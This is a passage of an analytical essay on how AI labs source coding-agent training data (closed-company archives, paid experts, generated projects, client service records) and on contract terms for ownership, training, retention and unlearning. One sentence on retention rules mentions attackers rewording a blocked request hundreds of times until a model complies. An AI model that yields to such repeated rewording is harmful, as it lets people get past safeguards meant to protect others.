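A closed company's archive is the closest substitute for service records, because it also comes from real work. ifeng's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026) gives the example of an employee who can't log in to a website. The complaint is in a support ticket, the engineers' discussion of the cause is in Slack, the solution is in an email, and the code change is in the repository. If the archive covers several years, it also shows what happened after the change, so the lab doesn't have to wait 90 days to learn whether it caused a fault.

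SimpleClosure, which helps startups shut down, opened a marketplace for such archives in April 2026. According to Gizmodo, Forbes reported that the company had handled nearly 100 deals over the previous year at $10,000 to $100,000 each. Heise's *Lucrative internal data* puts the total at more than $1m, so the average may have been close to the bottom of that range. But the captioning company cielo24 received "hundreds of thousands of dollars" for 13 years of messages, tickets and emails, according to beSpacific's *AI’s New Training Data*.

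By October the marketplace had handled over 150 deals, and SimpleClosure expected to return more than $10m to startups by the end of the year, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). That suggests a higher average price than in April. One founder received about $25,000 for a crypto startup's code and expected about $15,000 more for its documents and messages. Nick Heiner, who leads work on practice environments at the data company Surge AI, said the value depends on how varied and deep the conversations are. A good Slack archive alone can be worth more than a dull one sold with emails and calendars. But nobody has published a test of whether training on such records works better than the alternatives.

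Some buyers approach companies that are still operating. In late June, the startup Warmly announced that HubSpot would buy it. Eight days later, Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic, offered Warmly up to $300,000 for its Slack messages, code history, meeting transcripts and other records. Warmly's founder refused. Mercor has also advertised for startup technology chiefs who can authorise access to a production codebase. TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* reports that, according to Mercor, a few had accepted. SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026) reports that Google invited some Android developers in June to sell it their apps' code. The data broker Protege had handled at least $100m of deals by August, compared with about $30m in the same period of 2025, ifeng reports.

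The largest archive on sale came from Spirit Airlines, which stopped flying in May. At an auction in August, Google bid $10m for about 100 million emails and 500 million Teams messages, and Mercor bid $7.5m. Huxiu's *公司倒闭后，如何靠卖员工数据赚钱* (2026) calculates that Google's bid was worth 1.67 cents a message. A November court filing raised the count to 1.9 billion emails and 664 million Teams items, which would lower the price to about 0.4 cents each. The final price is uncertain. *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a later counterbid topped Google's offer, but accounts from October and November still name Google as the winner.

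These archives carry high legal risk. The attorney Greg Ewing called such data "legally radioactive", and Spirit's flight attendants' union objected to the sale on privacy grounds. The archives also have gaps. The median business-software company that SimpleClosure shut down had existed for 3.78 years, too short a time to show how code ages over a decade. If a lab wanted to know why a closed insurer grouped its storm claims, it might not find a clerk who could explain.

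### Paying experts

An AI company could pay a retired claims manager to explain the storm code. Mercor had a network of more than 300,000 experts in September 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), and *Mercor Wants to Buy Your Old Work to Train AI* reports that they earn $45 to $250 an hour. If an expert needed eight hours to write a task and its scoring guide, the task would cost $360 to $2,000 before Mercor's charges, about the same as buying an existing task. Five hundred experts working full time could write 4,000 tasks in less than two weeks, for $1.4m to $8m in pay.

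In practice it would take longer, because somebody has to check the work. Barber and Denain's interviewees found experts easy enough to recruit but hard to manage, and one worried that contractors would let a language model write the tasks. Experts may also leave out what seems too obvious to mention, as the insurer's senior clerk did when he or she never wrote down the rule about days of grace.

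Newly written tasks carry little legal risk, but Mercor now also offers to buy work that people produced for former employers, who may own it. Security is another concern, since Mercor lost its business with Meta because of a data breach, according to The Next Web's *A 23-year-old’s AI startup wants a $20bn valuation*.

### Generating projects automatically

Public repositories supply far more tasks than experts could write. Kourabi and Patel describe an automated process that starts with 450,000 public code changes and keeps only those that come with tests, fix at least one failing test and break nothing that worked before. This leaves 21,336 usable tasks, or 4.7%. *MindForge*, a 2026 paper, lists several other collections with more than 20,000 environments, including *daVinci-Env* (2026), and one with more than 800,000.

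Most of these tasks require one repair to existing code. *MindForge* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) instead creates tasks that require writing a whole program. The researchers take an open-source program that users control by typing commands, turn it into a form that runs but can't be read, and hide the original code. A strong model, GLM-5.2, receives the running program and its documentation and must write its own version, trying different inputs to work out what the program should do. If the insurer's grace-period check were such a program, the model could enter losses at 30 and 31 days and see that the program rejects only the second.

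Chen and colleagues began with 2,235 programs and used 562 of them. They trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, to imitate 973 records of GLM-5.2's work. On ProgramBench, which contains 200 similar rebuilding tasks, the smaller model passed an average of 49.51% of hidden tests, up from 37.98% before training. It also improved on all seven other benchmarks they tried, for example from 68.8% to 73.8% on SWE-bench Verified and from 1.8% to 15.9% on DeepSWE.

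This is good evidence that practice on simulated projects improves other kinds of software work, and it didn't require any clients. But the smaller model learned by imitating a stronger one, which scored 64.6% on ProgramBench. A lab that already has the strongest model would need another method, such as reinforcement learning. Copying a running program is also easier than working for a client, because a developer can test anything unclear about the program's behaviour, and that behaviour is always the correct specification. Clients sometimes ask for the wrong thing. The head of claims asked the engineer to block duplicates, and testing the old system would not have revealed that this would lose customers' photographs.

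### Using the lab's own work and products

A lab's own engineers make many more changes than its clients will share. If 1,000 engineers each made four changes a week, the lab would collect about 200,000 changes a year, along with the bug reports and incidents that followed. It could question the engineers about any of them and wouldn't need a client's permission. Alibaba's Qwen team has trained a model on sessions with in-house engineers. In-house work is probably a better source than client work for answering questions about maintenance, such as which design choices cause faults.

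Product use supplies even more data, as the volume of requests to Cursor's Tab shows. According to Mascarenhas, in *OpenAI and XAI Show Interest in Cursor’s Coding Data*, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic discussed licensing or buying Cursor's data before SpaceX bought the company. Kourabi and Patel note that Google can see how hundreds of millions of people use its document and spreadsheet software, but they expect internal politics to slow its use of that information for training.

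Both sources give a narrow view of the client. Engineers at a lab mostly build tools for other engineers, who can describe a fault precisely. A coding product records what a programmer typed, but not the conversation with a clerk that led to it.

The table sets these sources beside service records. The entries for delay and legal risk are rough judgements.

| Source | Price | Volume | Realism | Delay | Legal risk |
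|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought tasks | $200–$2,000 each | Thousands to order | Uneven | Weeks to months | Low |
| Closed companies | Mostly $10,000–$100,000 per archive | Hundreds of companies | High, but often nobody to question | Short, since outcomes are known | High |
| Paid experts | $45–$250 an hour | Thousands of tasks | Good for rules they remember | Weeks | Low for new work, high for former employers' files |
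| Generated projects | Mostly computing | Hundreds of thousands of tasks | Real code, no client | Days to weeks | Low with open licences |
| Own work and products | Staff time and storage | Very large | Real work, mainly by programmers | Hours for reactions, months for faults | Low for own code; users' data depends on their terms |
| Service records | By-product of paid work | Thousands of changes | High, with a client to question | Months | High without consent |

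### How much data a services business would produce

Suppose a lab had 500 engineers, about as many as OpenAI's in-house team, DeployCo and Anthropic's Ode have combined. In teams of five, they could run 100 projects. If each project involved 400 changes a year, like the insurer's, the total would be 40,000 a year. But the lab may train only on the work of clients who agree to it. If a tenth agreed, 4,000 changes would remain, and at a fault rate of 6%, about 240 of these would cause a fault. Even a tenth may be optimistic, since OpenAI has very few research partnerships of this kind.

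Four thousand changes are barely enough for one comparison a year. Detecting a fall in the fault rate from 6% to 4% takes about 3,720 changes with perfect tracing, and about 5,600 with the error rates of the best tracing agent. If all 100 clients consented, there could be enough changes to detect a fall from 6% to about 5.4% with perfect tracing. For this purpose, getting more clients to consent would help far more than hiring engineers.

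The 4,000 changes also come from only ten clients, and changes to the same system often fail for the same reasons. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample by a correction factor:

correction = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of changes per client and ρ is the correlation between the results of any two changes at one client. Even a correlation of 0.01 gives 1 + 399 × 0.01, or about 5, so the 4,000 changes would provide about as much information as 800 unrelated ones. The lab can avoid most of this loss by testing both models at every client, rather than one model at five clients and the other at the rest.

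Starting a services business to get data looks like poor value. Buying 4,000 tasks would cost between $0.8m and $8m, whereas 500 engineers at $400,000 each cost $200m a year. Even if every change became a usable task, the tasks would be worth at most 4% of the payroll. At the 4.7% yield of the public repositories, only about 190 of the 4,000 changes would become usable tasks. A careful supplier should do much better, because it can insist on tests and keep a working copy of the system for each change.

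A lab that already sells services should count only the extra cost of winning consent and preparing the records, since its clients' fees help pay the engineers. If the insurer agreed in return for a 5% discount on its $2m system, the lab would give up $100,000. That is $250 for each of a year's 400 changes, near the bottom of the price range for a bought task. But $100,000 is also as much as SimpleClosure's buyers typically pay for a closed company's whole archive, so the discount would make sense only if the lab valued exclusivity or the chance to question the clerks.

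### Untypical clients and missing mistakes

Clients who hire a frontier lab aren't typical. Many belong to private equity firms or are large enough to invest in the lab's venture, and OpenAI's in-house team picks some projects because they are unusually hard. The clients who agree to share records are an even narrower group. If hospitals and banks refuse while retailers agree, the lab will have fewer records from the industries where mistakes do the most harm.

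More data doesn't correct this kind of bias. Hard projects make a model look worse than it would at an ordinary company, while careful clients who withhold their most sensitive systems may make it look better. These two errors may not cancel out. The alternatives are also biased, since records from closed companies come only from businesses that failed or gave up.

Service records can also understate how often a model makes mistakes, because engineers fix some of them before the code enters the repository. Suppose a model drafts 100 changes, 20 of them faulty, and the engineers repair 15 of the faulty ones. The records then show a fault rate of 5%, when the model's real rate is 20%. They also leave out the mistakes that engineers easily recognise, which may be the ones the model makes most often.

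This can even make a better model look worse. Suppose an improved model produces only 12 faulty drafts in 100, but the engineers have come to trust it and catch just half of them. Six faulty drafts get through, so the recorded fault rate rises from 5% to 6%. To prevent this, the supplier has to keep the model's first draft as well as the final version, as Thrive Holdings and OpenAI did with tax returns. It also helps to record who reviewed each change and for how long.

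### The case for a few complete projects

Small collections have improved models before. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used 2,438 real tasks to raise the share of software issues that its agents solved by up to 19 percentage points. MindForge used 973 work records. Both trained models that were well below the frontier and so had more to learn. A model that has already practised on hundreds of thousands of repairs would gain little from 4,000 more, so client projects would have to teach it something other than repair.

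They could do so by giving researchers patterns to copy. In the insurer's project, only a senior clerk knew one important rule, another rule mattered only after a storm, and the first request was for the wrong remedy. With permission, a lab could keep that structure and invent 1,000 other organisations around it, such as a hospital where only the night staff know which test results must go straight to a doctor. This would produce more examples than ten clients could supply. Kourabi and Patel describe a simpler version for code, in which a lab with access to a private repository turns the repository's real changes into tasks, then adds artificial faults to create more.

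The remaining records are probably most useful for testing. An evaluation set of 400 independent changes measures a model's success rate to within about five percentage points, and a rival lab can't have trained on it. The client can also explain a disputed result, which a closed company usually can't. Ali Ansari, whose company micro1 sells labs a simulated holding company for AI agents to practise in, told Forbes that "the noise in the real-world environments is required to accurately test models".

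A lab could do all of this with 50 engineers rather than 500, provided that it chose clients who would share their records. Fifty engineers could staff ten projects with teams of five, and OpenAI's in-house team was about that size at the end of 2025. The lab could then run a comparison that nobody has published. It would train one copy of a model on generated projects alone and another on the same projects plus the real records of eight clients, then test both on the other two clients. Two clients are too few to settle the question, but the lab could repeat the experiment, holding back a different pair each time, until it had tested on all ten.

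## Settling who owns the records and who may train on them

A lab that wanted to train on eight clients' projects and test on two others would need permission from all ten. With the insurer, for example, it would have to settle who owns the code, the records and the evaluation sets, what the lab may keep, what it may train on, who may benefit, and for how long. The labs' standard contracts cover most of these issues for text that passes through a model, but far fewer for an engineer who sits beside the clerks.

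### Who owns the code, the records and the evaluation sets

In contracts for model access, customer content means the input a client gives an AI service and the output it gets back. Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement, the client keeps its rights in the input and owns the output. The version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* for US government buyers divides the rights the same way.

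Although the client owns the output, both labs forbid customers to train competing models on it. OpenAI makes an exception for models that mainly sort or classify data, as long as the customer doesn't distribute them. For example, if OpenAI's model labelled pairs of claims as duplicates or not, the insurer could use the labels to train a private duplicate detector, but not a general assistant that competes with ChatGPT.

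Ownership of a whole software project is less simple. Under US copyright law, an outside supplier usually owns the code it writes unless it signs the rights over, so the insurer needs a written assignment. Ode would probably give one more readily than Anthropic's own engineers would. But US copyright protects only human authorship, so the parts that a model wrote with little human input may have no owner. OpenAI's agreement allows for this by assigning the client OpenAI's rights in the output "if any". If nobody owns those parts, the insurer would depend on a confidentiality clause to stop the supplier from reusing them.

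Other companies may also have rights in the system. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) warn that generated code may fall under third-party licences, including open-source ones. Some OpenAI services also come with software that the client installs on its own computers but may not modify and must delete when the agreement ends. Before signing, the insurer should find out which parts of the claims system it would lose if it changed supplier.

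The contract needs a separate clause for the evaluation sets. The set for duplicate claims combines the insurer's claims, a clerk's judgements and the supplier's grading code. The insurer needs all three to test a rival's model, and the supplier would like a copy to test its own next model. An assignment of "the software" might cover only the grading code.

### What an engineer sees, writes and remembers

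OpenAI's current agreement took effect in January 2026. According to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, it applies to OpenAI's APIs, its business versions of ChatGPT and "other services for customers who are businesses and developers", a phrase that might include engineering work. But the May 2025 version defined the services as those available in the customer's account, along with related software and tools. Under that definition, a clerk's in-person explanation of the storm code isn't customer content.

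The protection for that one fact would change as it moved through the project. The table applies the May 2025 wording.

| Where the storm rule is | Customer content? | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| In the engineer's notes | No | Confidentiality, if the agreement covers the engineer's work |
| In a prompt sent from the insurer's account | Yes | OpenAI may not use it to improve its services |
| In a prompt sent from the supplier's own account | Probably not, since the insurer isn't the customer there | Confidentiality |
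| In the engineer's memory | No | Confidentiality, which is hard to enforce |

Confidentiality covers customer content and any other business or technical information that the recipient should recognise as confidential. The recipient may use this information only to exercise its rights and meet its obligations under the agreement. Training a general model for other customers would be hard to justify on either ground.

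The clause has two weaknesses for the insurer. It doesn't cover anything the supplier develops independently, and after two years of work in insurance, the supplier may find it hard to separate its own ideas from the client's. The May 2025 agreement also omits confidentiality from its list of clauses that survive the end of the contract, though that list includes OpenAI's right to use feedback. Duties that arose before the contract ended may continue anyway, but the insurer could ask OpenAI to add confidentiality to the list, as in the version that the US government's purchasing agency approved in April 2026.

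The insurer also has to know which company it is dealing with. OpenAI may share confidential information with affiliates that need it, and DeployCo is an affiliate because OpenAI controls it. Anthropic probably doesn't control Ode, so an Ode client needs a separate promise about what Ode may pass to Anthropic.

Neither DeployCo nor Ode seems to have published its client terms. OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* sets out a subcontractor's obligations to OpenAI and doesn't cover OpenAI's obligations to clients. The best public evidence of DeployCo's practice is therefore Fournier's statement to The Decoder about training only at a customer's request, but an insurer couldn't enforce a statement in an interview as it could a contract.

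### What the supplier may train on

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud all restrict training on customer content by default. According to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, OpenAI doesn't train on data from its business products or its API unless the customer opts in. Anthropic's terms bar it from training on customer content. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms* confirms that the standard version has the same rule and was still dated June 2025 in October 2026. Google Cloud's terms have required a customer's permission or instruction before Google trains models on that customer's data.

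The wording of these promises can affect whether a supplier may test models on a client's records. OpenAI promises not to use customer content "to develop or improve the Services" without explicit agreement, while Anthropic promises not to "train models" on it. Running the insurer's evaluation set on an unreleased model to see whether the model is ready would help develop a service, so OpenAI's wording seems to forbid it. Anthropic's ban on training wouldn't apply, because a test doesn't change the model's weights, though its confidentiality clause probably would. The insurer's contract should address testing explicitly, since it may be the most valuable use of a client's records.

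OpenAI's promise was once unconditional. Its *Business terms* (2023) did not include the exception "unless Customer explicitly agrees to such use". Both labs now let customers agree to training. OpenAI has a setting in its API dashboard, and Anthropic has the Development Partner Program. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* allow it to train on what participants submit. *About the Development Partner Program* describes a setting for sharing sessions with the coding tool Claude Code. This setting applies to everyone in the organisation, and Anthropic tells them that their employer has enrolled.

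Feedback is an easier way to release data by accident. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may train on a business customer's chats and coding sessions if the customer reports a bug or uses the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. A clerk who gives a thumbs-down to a bad summary of an injury claim could therefore send Anthropic the claimant's medical details. OpenAI's agreement gives it the right to use feedback "without restriction or compensation", but doesn't settle what happens when a bug report includes customer content.

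This exception is especially important in a services project. OpenAI's agreement counts a client's consultants as users, so the supplier's engineer may work from the insurer's account. Part of the engineer's job is to report where the model fails, so the contract should specify who may send such reports and whether they may include real claims.

### For whose benefit

The US government's version of the agreement has the strictest wording of these documents. OpenAI may not train any model on the government's content, or use the content "for commercial advantage", without explicit agreement. The one exception is tuning and similar work done "solely for the benefit and use of Customer". That would let the supplier tune a copy of the model on the insurer's corrected forms, but not use those forms to train the model that other insurers use.

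A regional insurer has less bargaining power than a government but may still get such a clause. Redress Compliance's *OpenAI enterprise data privacy terms* (2026) reports that in roughly 12 of 30 contract reviews, clients with mid-six-figure spending obtained specific terms on retention, subcontractors or deletion. The insurer's $600,000 a year in model use would fall in that range. Redress Compliance sells negotiation advice, so it has a reason to present negotiation as worthwhile, but its explanation is plausible: the successful requests repeated promises OpenAI had already published, so OpenAI's lawyers could easily accept them.

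Redress Compliance also advises clients to put the promises in the order form, the document that both sides sign for a particular purchase. Under the May 2025 terms, the order form overrides the general agreement. OpenAI can change that agreement on 30 days' notice, but the changes generally don't apply to order forms signed earlier.

For the engineering work, the insurer has to write its own clauses. Suppose the contract contains an ordinary confidentiality clause and this assignment: "The supplier assigns to the insurer all rights in the code, tests and records it makes for this project." The parties might then add one of these invented sentences:

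- Know-how: "The supplier's staff may use general ideas and skills that they remember from the project."
- De-identified data: "The supplier may use project records to improve its products after removing all names."
- Sole benefit: "The supplier may train models on project records only for the insurer's own use."

| Added sentence | Reuse the merging code for another insurer | Build practice tasks around the storm rule | Train on the clerks' corrections |
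|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No |
| Know-how | No, but engineers may write similar code from scratch | Perhaps, if the rule counts as a general idea | No |
| De-identified data | Probably, since the code contains no names | Yes | Yes, without names |
| Sole benefit | No | Only for the insurer's copy of the model | Only for the insurer's copy |

Suppliers can reasonably want the know-how sentence, because an engineer can't forget how to detect duplicate claims before starting the next job. But the insurer should make sure the sentence covers only what "staff" "remember". If it covered whatever "the supplier" remembers, the supplier might argue that an AI agent's stored notes, or even a model's weights, were a kind of memory.

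The sentence on de-identified data gives away the most, though it sounds harmless. Removing names partly protects policyholders, but a claim for two vans damaged by hail in one village on a certain day may still identify their owner. It doesn't protect the insurer at all, because the storm code and the days of grace contain no names to remove. The standard terms don't give OpenAI this permission. The data processing addendum (OpenAI, 2025) covers de-identified data only where the customer permits or instructs OpenAI to use data in that form, and OpenAI then has to prevent anyone from linking the data to a person again.

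An insurer that refuses all three sentences could still offer a narrower one: "The supplier may tell its researchers about general weaknesses of its models, without the insurer's data or business rules." An engineer could then report that the model confuses dates on handwritten forms, and researchers could make their own examples, at little risk to the insurer.

### Rights the insurer can't sign away

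Owning the code doesn't mean the insurer owns everything in the project's records, which include details of policyholders' injuries, clerks' messages and perhaps pages from the old policy database's manual. Under OpenAI's agreement, the customer promises that it has the rights to everything it submits and covers third-party claims over that content, so the insurer may have to pay if it lacks those rights.

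If the insurer has policyholders in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how it may use their data. Under the principle of purpose limitation, a company must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not later use it in a way that is incompatible with them. The GDPR also distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use the data, from a processor, which acts on the controller's instructions. Under OpenAI's addendum, the client is normally the controller and OpenAI is a processor that uses the data only to deliver the service.

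A policyholder who reports a burst pipe gives the insurer an address and photographs so that it can settle the claim. If the supplier used the photographs to train a general model, it would be pursuing its own purpose, so the GDPR would treat it as a controller for that training. The supplier would need its own legal basis, and the insurer would have to justify handing over the photographs. Medical details in injury claims have stricter protection. A clause in the contract between the insurer and the supplier can't satisfy these requirements.

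The clerks have rights too, because the records show who made which mistake and how long each task took. In Germany, for example, a works council may have a say before an employer introduces a system that can monitor staff. The insurer's licence for the old database may also forbid it to show the manuals or file formats to outsiders, and assigning the new code to the insurer doesn't remove that restriction.

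Trade secret law protects some of the insurer's own knowledge, but only if the information is valuable because it is secret and the insurer takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The insurer can share such information with a supplier under a confidentiality clause without losing this protection. Letting the supplier train a general model on it is riskier, because the model might reproduce it for a competitor. The days of grace are probably worth little to a rival, but the claim size at which the insurer calls in a fraud investigator is worth much more and would also be useful to fraudsters.

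In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act when a company breaks its promises about data. It accused Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, of promising to delete the photos of users who closed their accounts and then keeping them. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete those photos and the facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported. The agency reportedly asked for documents on privacy policies, among other subjects. A subpoena demands evidence and does not establish that either company broke a promise.

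### What Thrive Holdings gave OpenAI

OpenAI's deal with Thrive Holdings is the best-known case of a lab gaining access to the records of businesses it works with, and published accounts differ on what OpenAI may do with those records. *OpenAI takes stake in Thrive Holdings in latest enterprise AI push*, a Reuters story carried by LexisNexis, reports that Thrive Holdings owns the products and intellectual property the two companies create together. Anuj Mehndiratta, who oversees Thrive Holdings, said that OpenAI learns from seeing its models tested and refined in real businesses, and that what it learns can inform its wider research.

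The Financial Times reported that OpenAI has a broader right to access data from Thrive Holdings' companies and use it to train future models, according to Tech Edition's *OpenAI enters circular ownership deal with Thrive Holdings*. Jessica Davis, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Channel Dive that OpenAI will be able to train on data from Shield Technology Partners, a part of the group that had bought seven IT support companies.

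The accounts can all be true. Thrive Holdings can own a finished tax product and still license the data behind it, and "insights" could mean anything from a researcher's notes to a trained model. Mehndiratta has first-hand knowledge of the deal, but he described what OpenAI gains, not what the contract permits. Davis was commenting as an outsider. The companies haven't published the contract, but the most likely reading is that it allows OpenAI to train on at least some of the data. Nobody has shown that OpenAI has trained a general model on any of it.

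To train on the tax returns in Tax AI, OpenAI would probably need the taxpayers' permission as well as a licence from Thrive Holdings. With limited exceptions, US law bars tax preparers from using or disclosing information from a client's return for anything other than preparing the return, unless the client consents. That rule doesn't cover IT support tickets, but the tickets can contain passwords and network details that belong to the support companies' customers.

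### How long the supplier may keep the records

Keeping a record and training on it are separate acts. A lab can store prompts for 30 days to look for misuse without ever training on them, or train on a record and delete it the same night. A promise not to train therefore doesn't protect stored data from a thief or a court. In 2025 the court in the New York Times' copyright case made OpenAI keep content that it would normally have deleted, including standard API traffic. According to Redress Compliance, that duty ended on 26 September 2025. It never covered customers with zero data retention, whose prompts and answers OpenAI doesn't store after processing.

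Anthropic changed its retention rules in June 2026 but not its rule on training. It required every business that used its new model Claude Fable 5 to let it keep conversations for 30 days, even if it had earlier promised that business zero retention. It could also keep flagged content for up to two years. Anthropic's service terms call models with this requirement "Covered Models". The company wanted to detect attacks that appear only across many requests, such as rewording a blocked request hundreds of times until one version works. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use the model.

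Both labs announced a different approach in August. OpenAI said that business customers could keep zero retention with its most capable models, according to *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* (Willing, 2026). The data would stay on the client's systems, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with a key the client controls. Software would check it for misuse and send OpenAI only a label for the type of activity. Anthropic planned to let clients store the 30 days of conversations on servers of their choice. Until that system was ready, eligible clients could use Fable 5 and 5.1 without Anthropic retaining any data. At the time, neither company had explained in detail how its software would read data that its employees couldn't see.

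Zero retention also doesn't cover all the data in a project like the insurer's. Redress Compliance notes that uploaded files and tuning jobs remain on OpenAI's servers until the customer deletes them. If the supplier uploaded the clerks' corrected forms to tune a model, the forms would stay there even if OpenAI stored none of the daily prompts.

The labs' promises to delete records at the end of a contract differ in scope. Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI deletes customer content within 30 days, unless the law requires it to keep something or the client agrees otherwise. Its addendum on personal data requires it to return or delete that data on the client's instruction but sets no deadline. Anthropic's terms require it to destroy confidential information promptly on request, except for automatic backups and anything the law requires it to keep. That promise could cover an engineer's notes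 as well as prompts, if the terms apply to the engineer's work.

The supplier would lose some of the most useful information if it deleted its records quickly. If it deleted everything 30 days after its last code change, it could not connect that change to a fault a clerk reported on day 60. The insurer could let it keep the code history and fault reports for 90 days after the work ends, but require it to delete claims, photographs and recordings at once.

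### Removing records from a trained model

Deleting a file removes the file, but a model that has trained on it keeps the effect. A model with a single weight shows why the effect is hard to undo. Suppose the weight is the model's estimate of how many days customers take to send in a form, and training moves it halfway towards each new record:

new weight = old weight + 0.5 × (record − old weight)

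| Records used | After first record | After second | After third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20 and 30 days | 5 | 12.5 | 21.25 |
| 20 and 30 days | 10 | 20 | |

The client that supplied the first record now asks the lab to remove it. Training without that record would have left the weight at 20 instead of 21.25. The record moved the weight from 0 to 5, but subtracting 5 from 21.25 gives 16.25, which is wrong because each later step depended on where the earlier ones had left the weight. The lab can easily work out the right answer for one weight and three records, but with billions of weights and a very long series of steps, the only sure method is to repeat the training without the record.

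Researchers have developed faster methods, called machine unlearning, which adjust a finished model until it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. But it is hard to prove that the information is gone, because a model that no longer answers one question about the storm code may still reveal the code in reply to another. A lab can also filter the model's answers, but this only hides what the model has learned.

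Existing opt-outs apply mainly to the future. Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* promises that the company won't use a deleted conversation for future training, but doesn't extend that promise to models already trained on it. A business that leaves the Development Partner Program can stop sharing new sessions, but Anthropic may store the earlier ones for up to two years. Willing cites the privacy company Incogni as saying that opting out doesn't remove information already in a model.

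The effect can also pass to later models. If a model that had learned the insurer's rules rewrote training examples for its successor, as Grok 4.5 did, deleting the first model would leave the successor in place. A regulator could order a company to delete every affected model, as the FTC did with Everalbum, but losing frontier models over one client's records would be an enormous penalty for a lab.

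Tuning a separate copy for the insurer avoids most of these problems. The lab doesn't train its general model on the insurer's files, and it deletes both the copy and the files when the contract ends. If the insurer agrees to general training, it should assume it can't withdraw permission for models already trained. It can still limit which records the lab may use, set a date after which no new training run may include them, and forbid the lab from using the resulting model to produce training data that imitates the insurer's claims.

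## Protecting clients from a supplier that may compete with them

Even if the supplier honors the contract, the insurer has reasons to be careful. The supplier's engineers remember what they learned, its owners have other investments, and the lab behind it may start selling software to the insurer's rivals.

### Lessons that reach a rival insurer

The supplier's engineers needed a clerk's help to learn that customers often phone first and send photographs later. At a second insurer, they would ask about photographs on the first day. A contract allows this if it lets staff use general ideas they remember. OpenAI presents applying lessons from one client to another as a strength of DeployCo, whose partners work with thousands of organisations and so give it "a broad view of where AI can create value".

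When a supplier reuses what it learned from a client, the harm to that client depends on whether the knowledge helps it win customers. An insurer loses little if rivals learn how it merges duplicate claims, because few people choose an insurer for that, and it benefits in turn from what the supplier learns from other clients. A better method of pricing storm damage is more sensitive, because the insurer can no longer undercut a rival that adopts it. The insurer can therefore identify its sensitive knowledge before the project starts and keep the pricing method from the supplier's engineers, who don't need it to build a claims system.

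### Labs that compete with their customers

Startups that build products on a lab's models face a more direct threat, and law is the clearest example. Harvey sells AI software to law firms. OpenAI invested in it and helped it train a custom model of case law, which OpenAI later described as the first of its kind. According to Mandal and Sinha's *Defensible Moats for Vertical AI Application Companies in a New Competitive Landscape*, Anthropic then entered Harvey's market with legal add-ons in February 2026 and Claude for Legal in May, and OpenAI announced in June that it was building a legal product too. OpenAI had been a customer of Ironclad, a contract-software company, and hired one of its co-founders to lead that work (Legal IT Insider's *OpenAI launches legal vertical with hire of Ironclad co-founder*). Claude for Legal also connects to Harvey's software, so Anthropic is now Harvey's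 supplier and partner as well as its rival.

No public evidence shows that either lab used Harvey's data to plan its product. Neither needed to, because Harvey's multibillion-dollar valuation had already made the demand obvious. A lab can also see from its billing records which customers are growing fast, and the definition of customer content in OpenAI's May 2025 agreement doesn't obviously cover how much a customer buys.

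A lab can also stop supplying a customer. In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of the coding startup Windsurf's access to Claude models, amid reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Anthropic was also promoting its own coding tool, Claude Code. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French lab Mistral, has used the case to warn European companies about closed models, according to *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026).

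OpenAI similarly decided to stop supplying Cursor after SpaceX bought the company. It gave notice on 28 August that it would end the contract on 12 November and wouldn't supply new models in the meantime (*Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, 2026). OpenAI said it couldn't trust SpaceX to follow its terms because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure" (Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition*). OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, so Cursor could manage without them.

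Both labs' reason was understandable, because few companies want to supply their best product to a competitor's subsidiary. But an insurer whose claims system ran on one model would struggle to replace it in 76 days. European law wouldn't help much, because its switching rules protect customers who leave a provider, not those the provider drops, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026). The insurer could ask its supplier for a year's notice.

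An insurer is otherwise safer from competition by a lab than a startup is, because the lab would need licences and a lot of capital to sell insurance. It could fairly easily turn a claims system into a product for other insurers, though.

### Advice on which model to buy

Suppose a rival's model reads claims just as well for half the price. Switching would save the insurer $300,000 of the $600,000 it pays each year, but it would cost the lab $360,000 a year in profit, at the 60% margin assumed earlier. An engineer employed by the lab could protect that profit without giving dishonest advice, just by not testing the rival model.

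The same incentive affects how much the system uses the model. *Anthropic passes OpenAI in business adoption* cites a warning from the lead economist at Ramp, a business-spending company, that Anthropic earns more when customers use its models more, even where a cheaper option would do. Uber had already spent its whole 2026 AI budget on Claude.

A change of owner can affect a supplier's advice. Fractional AI, for example, gave up its partnership with OpenAI when it became part of Ode. Ode can still use other labs' models, but The Next Web's *Anthropic and Blackstone bet the next fortune in AI is implementation* describes its approach as "Claude-first", with rival models used where Claude can't do the job. This gives Ode less freedom than a supplier that can choose the cheapest model that works.

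Eddie Siegel, Ode's chief technology officer, says that choosing a model matters but takes little of the effort, and compares it to choosing a programming language. He is probably right about the engineers' time, but the client keeps paying for the model every year after the engineers have left. Ode does have one reason to recommend a cheaper model if its bonus depends on the client's operating profit, because a smaller bill raises the bonus.

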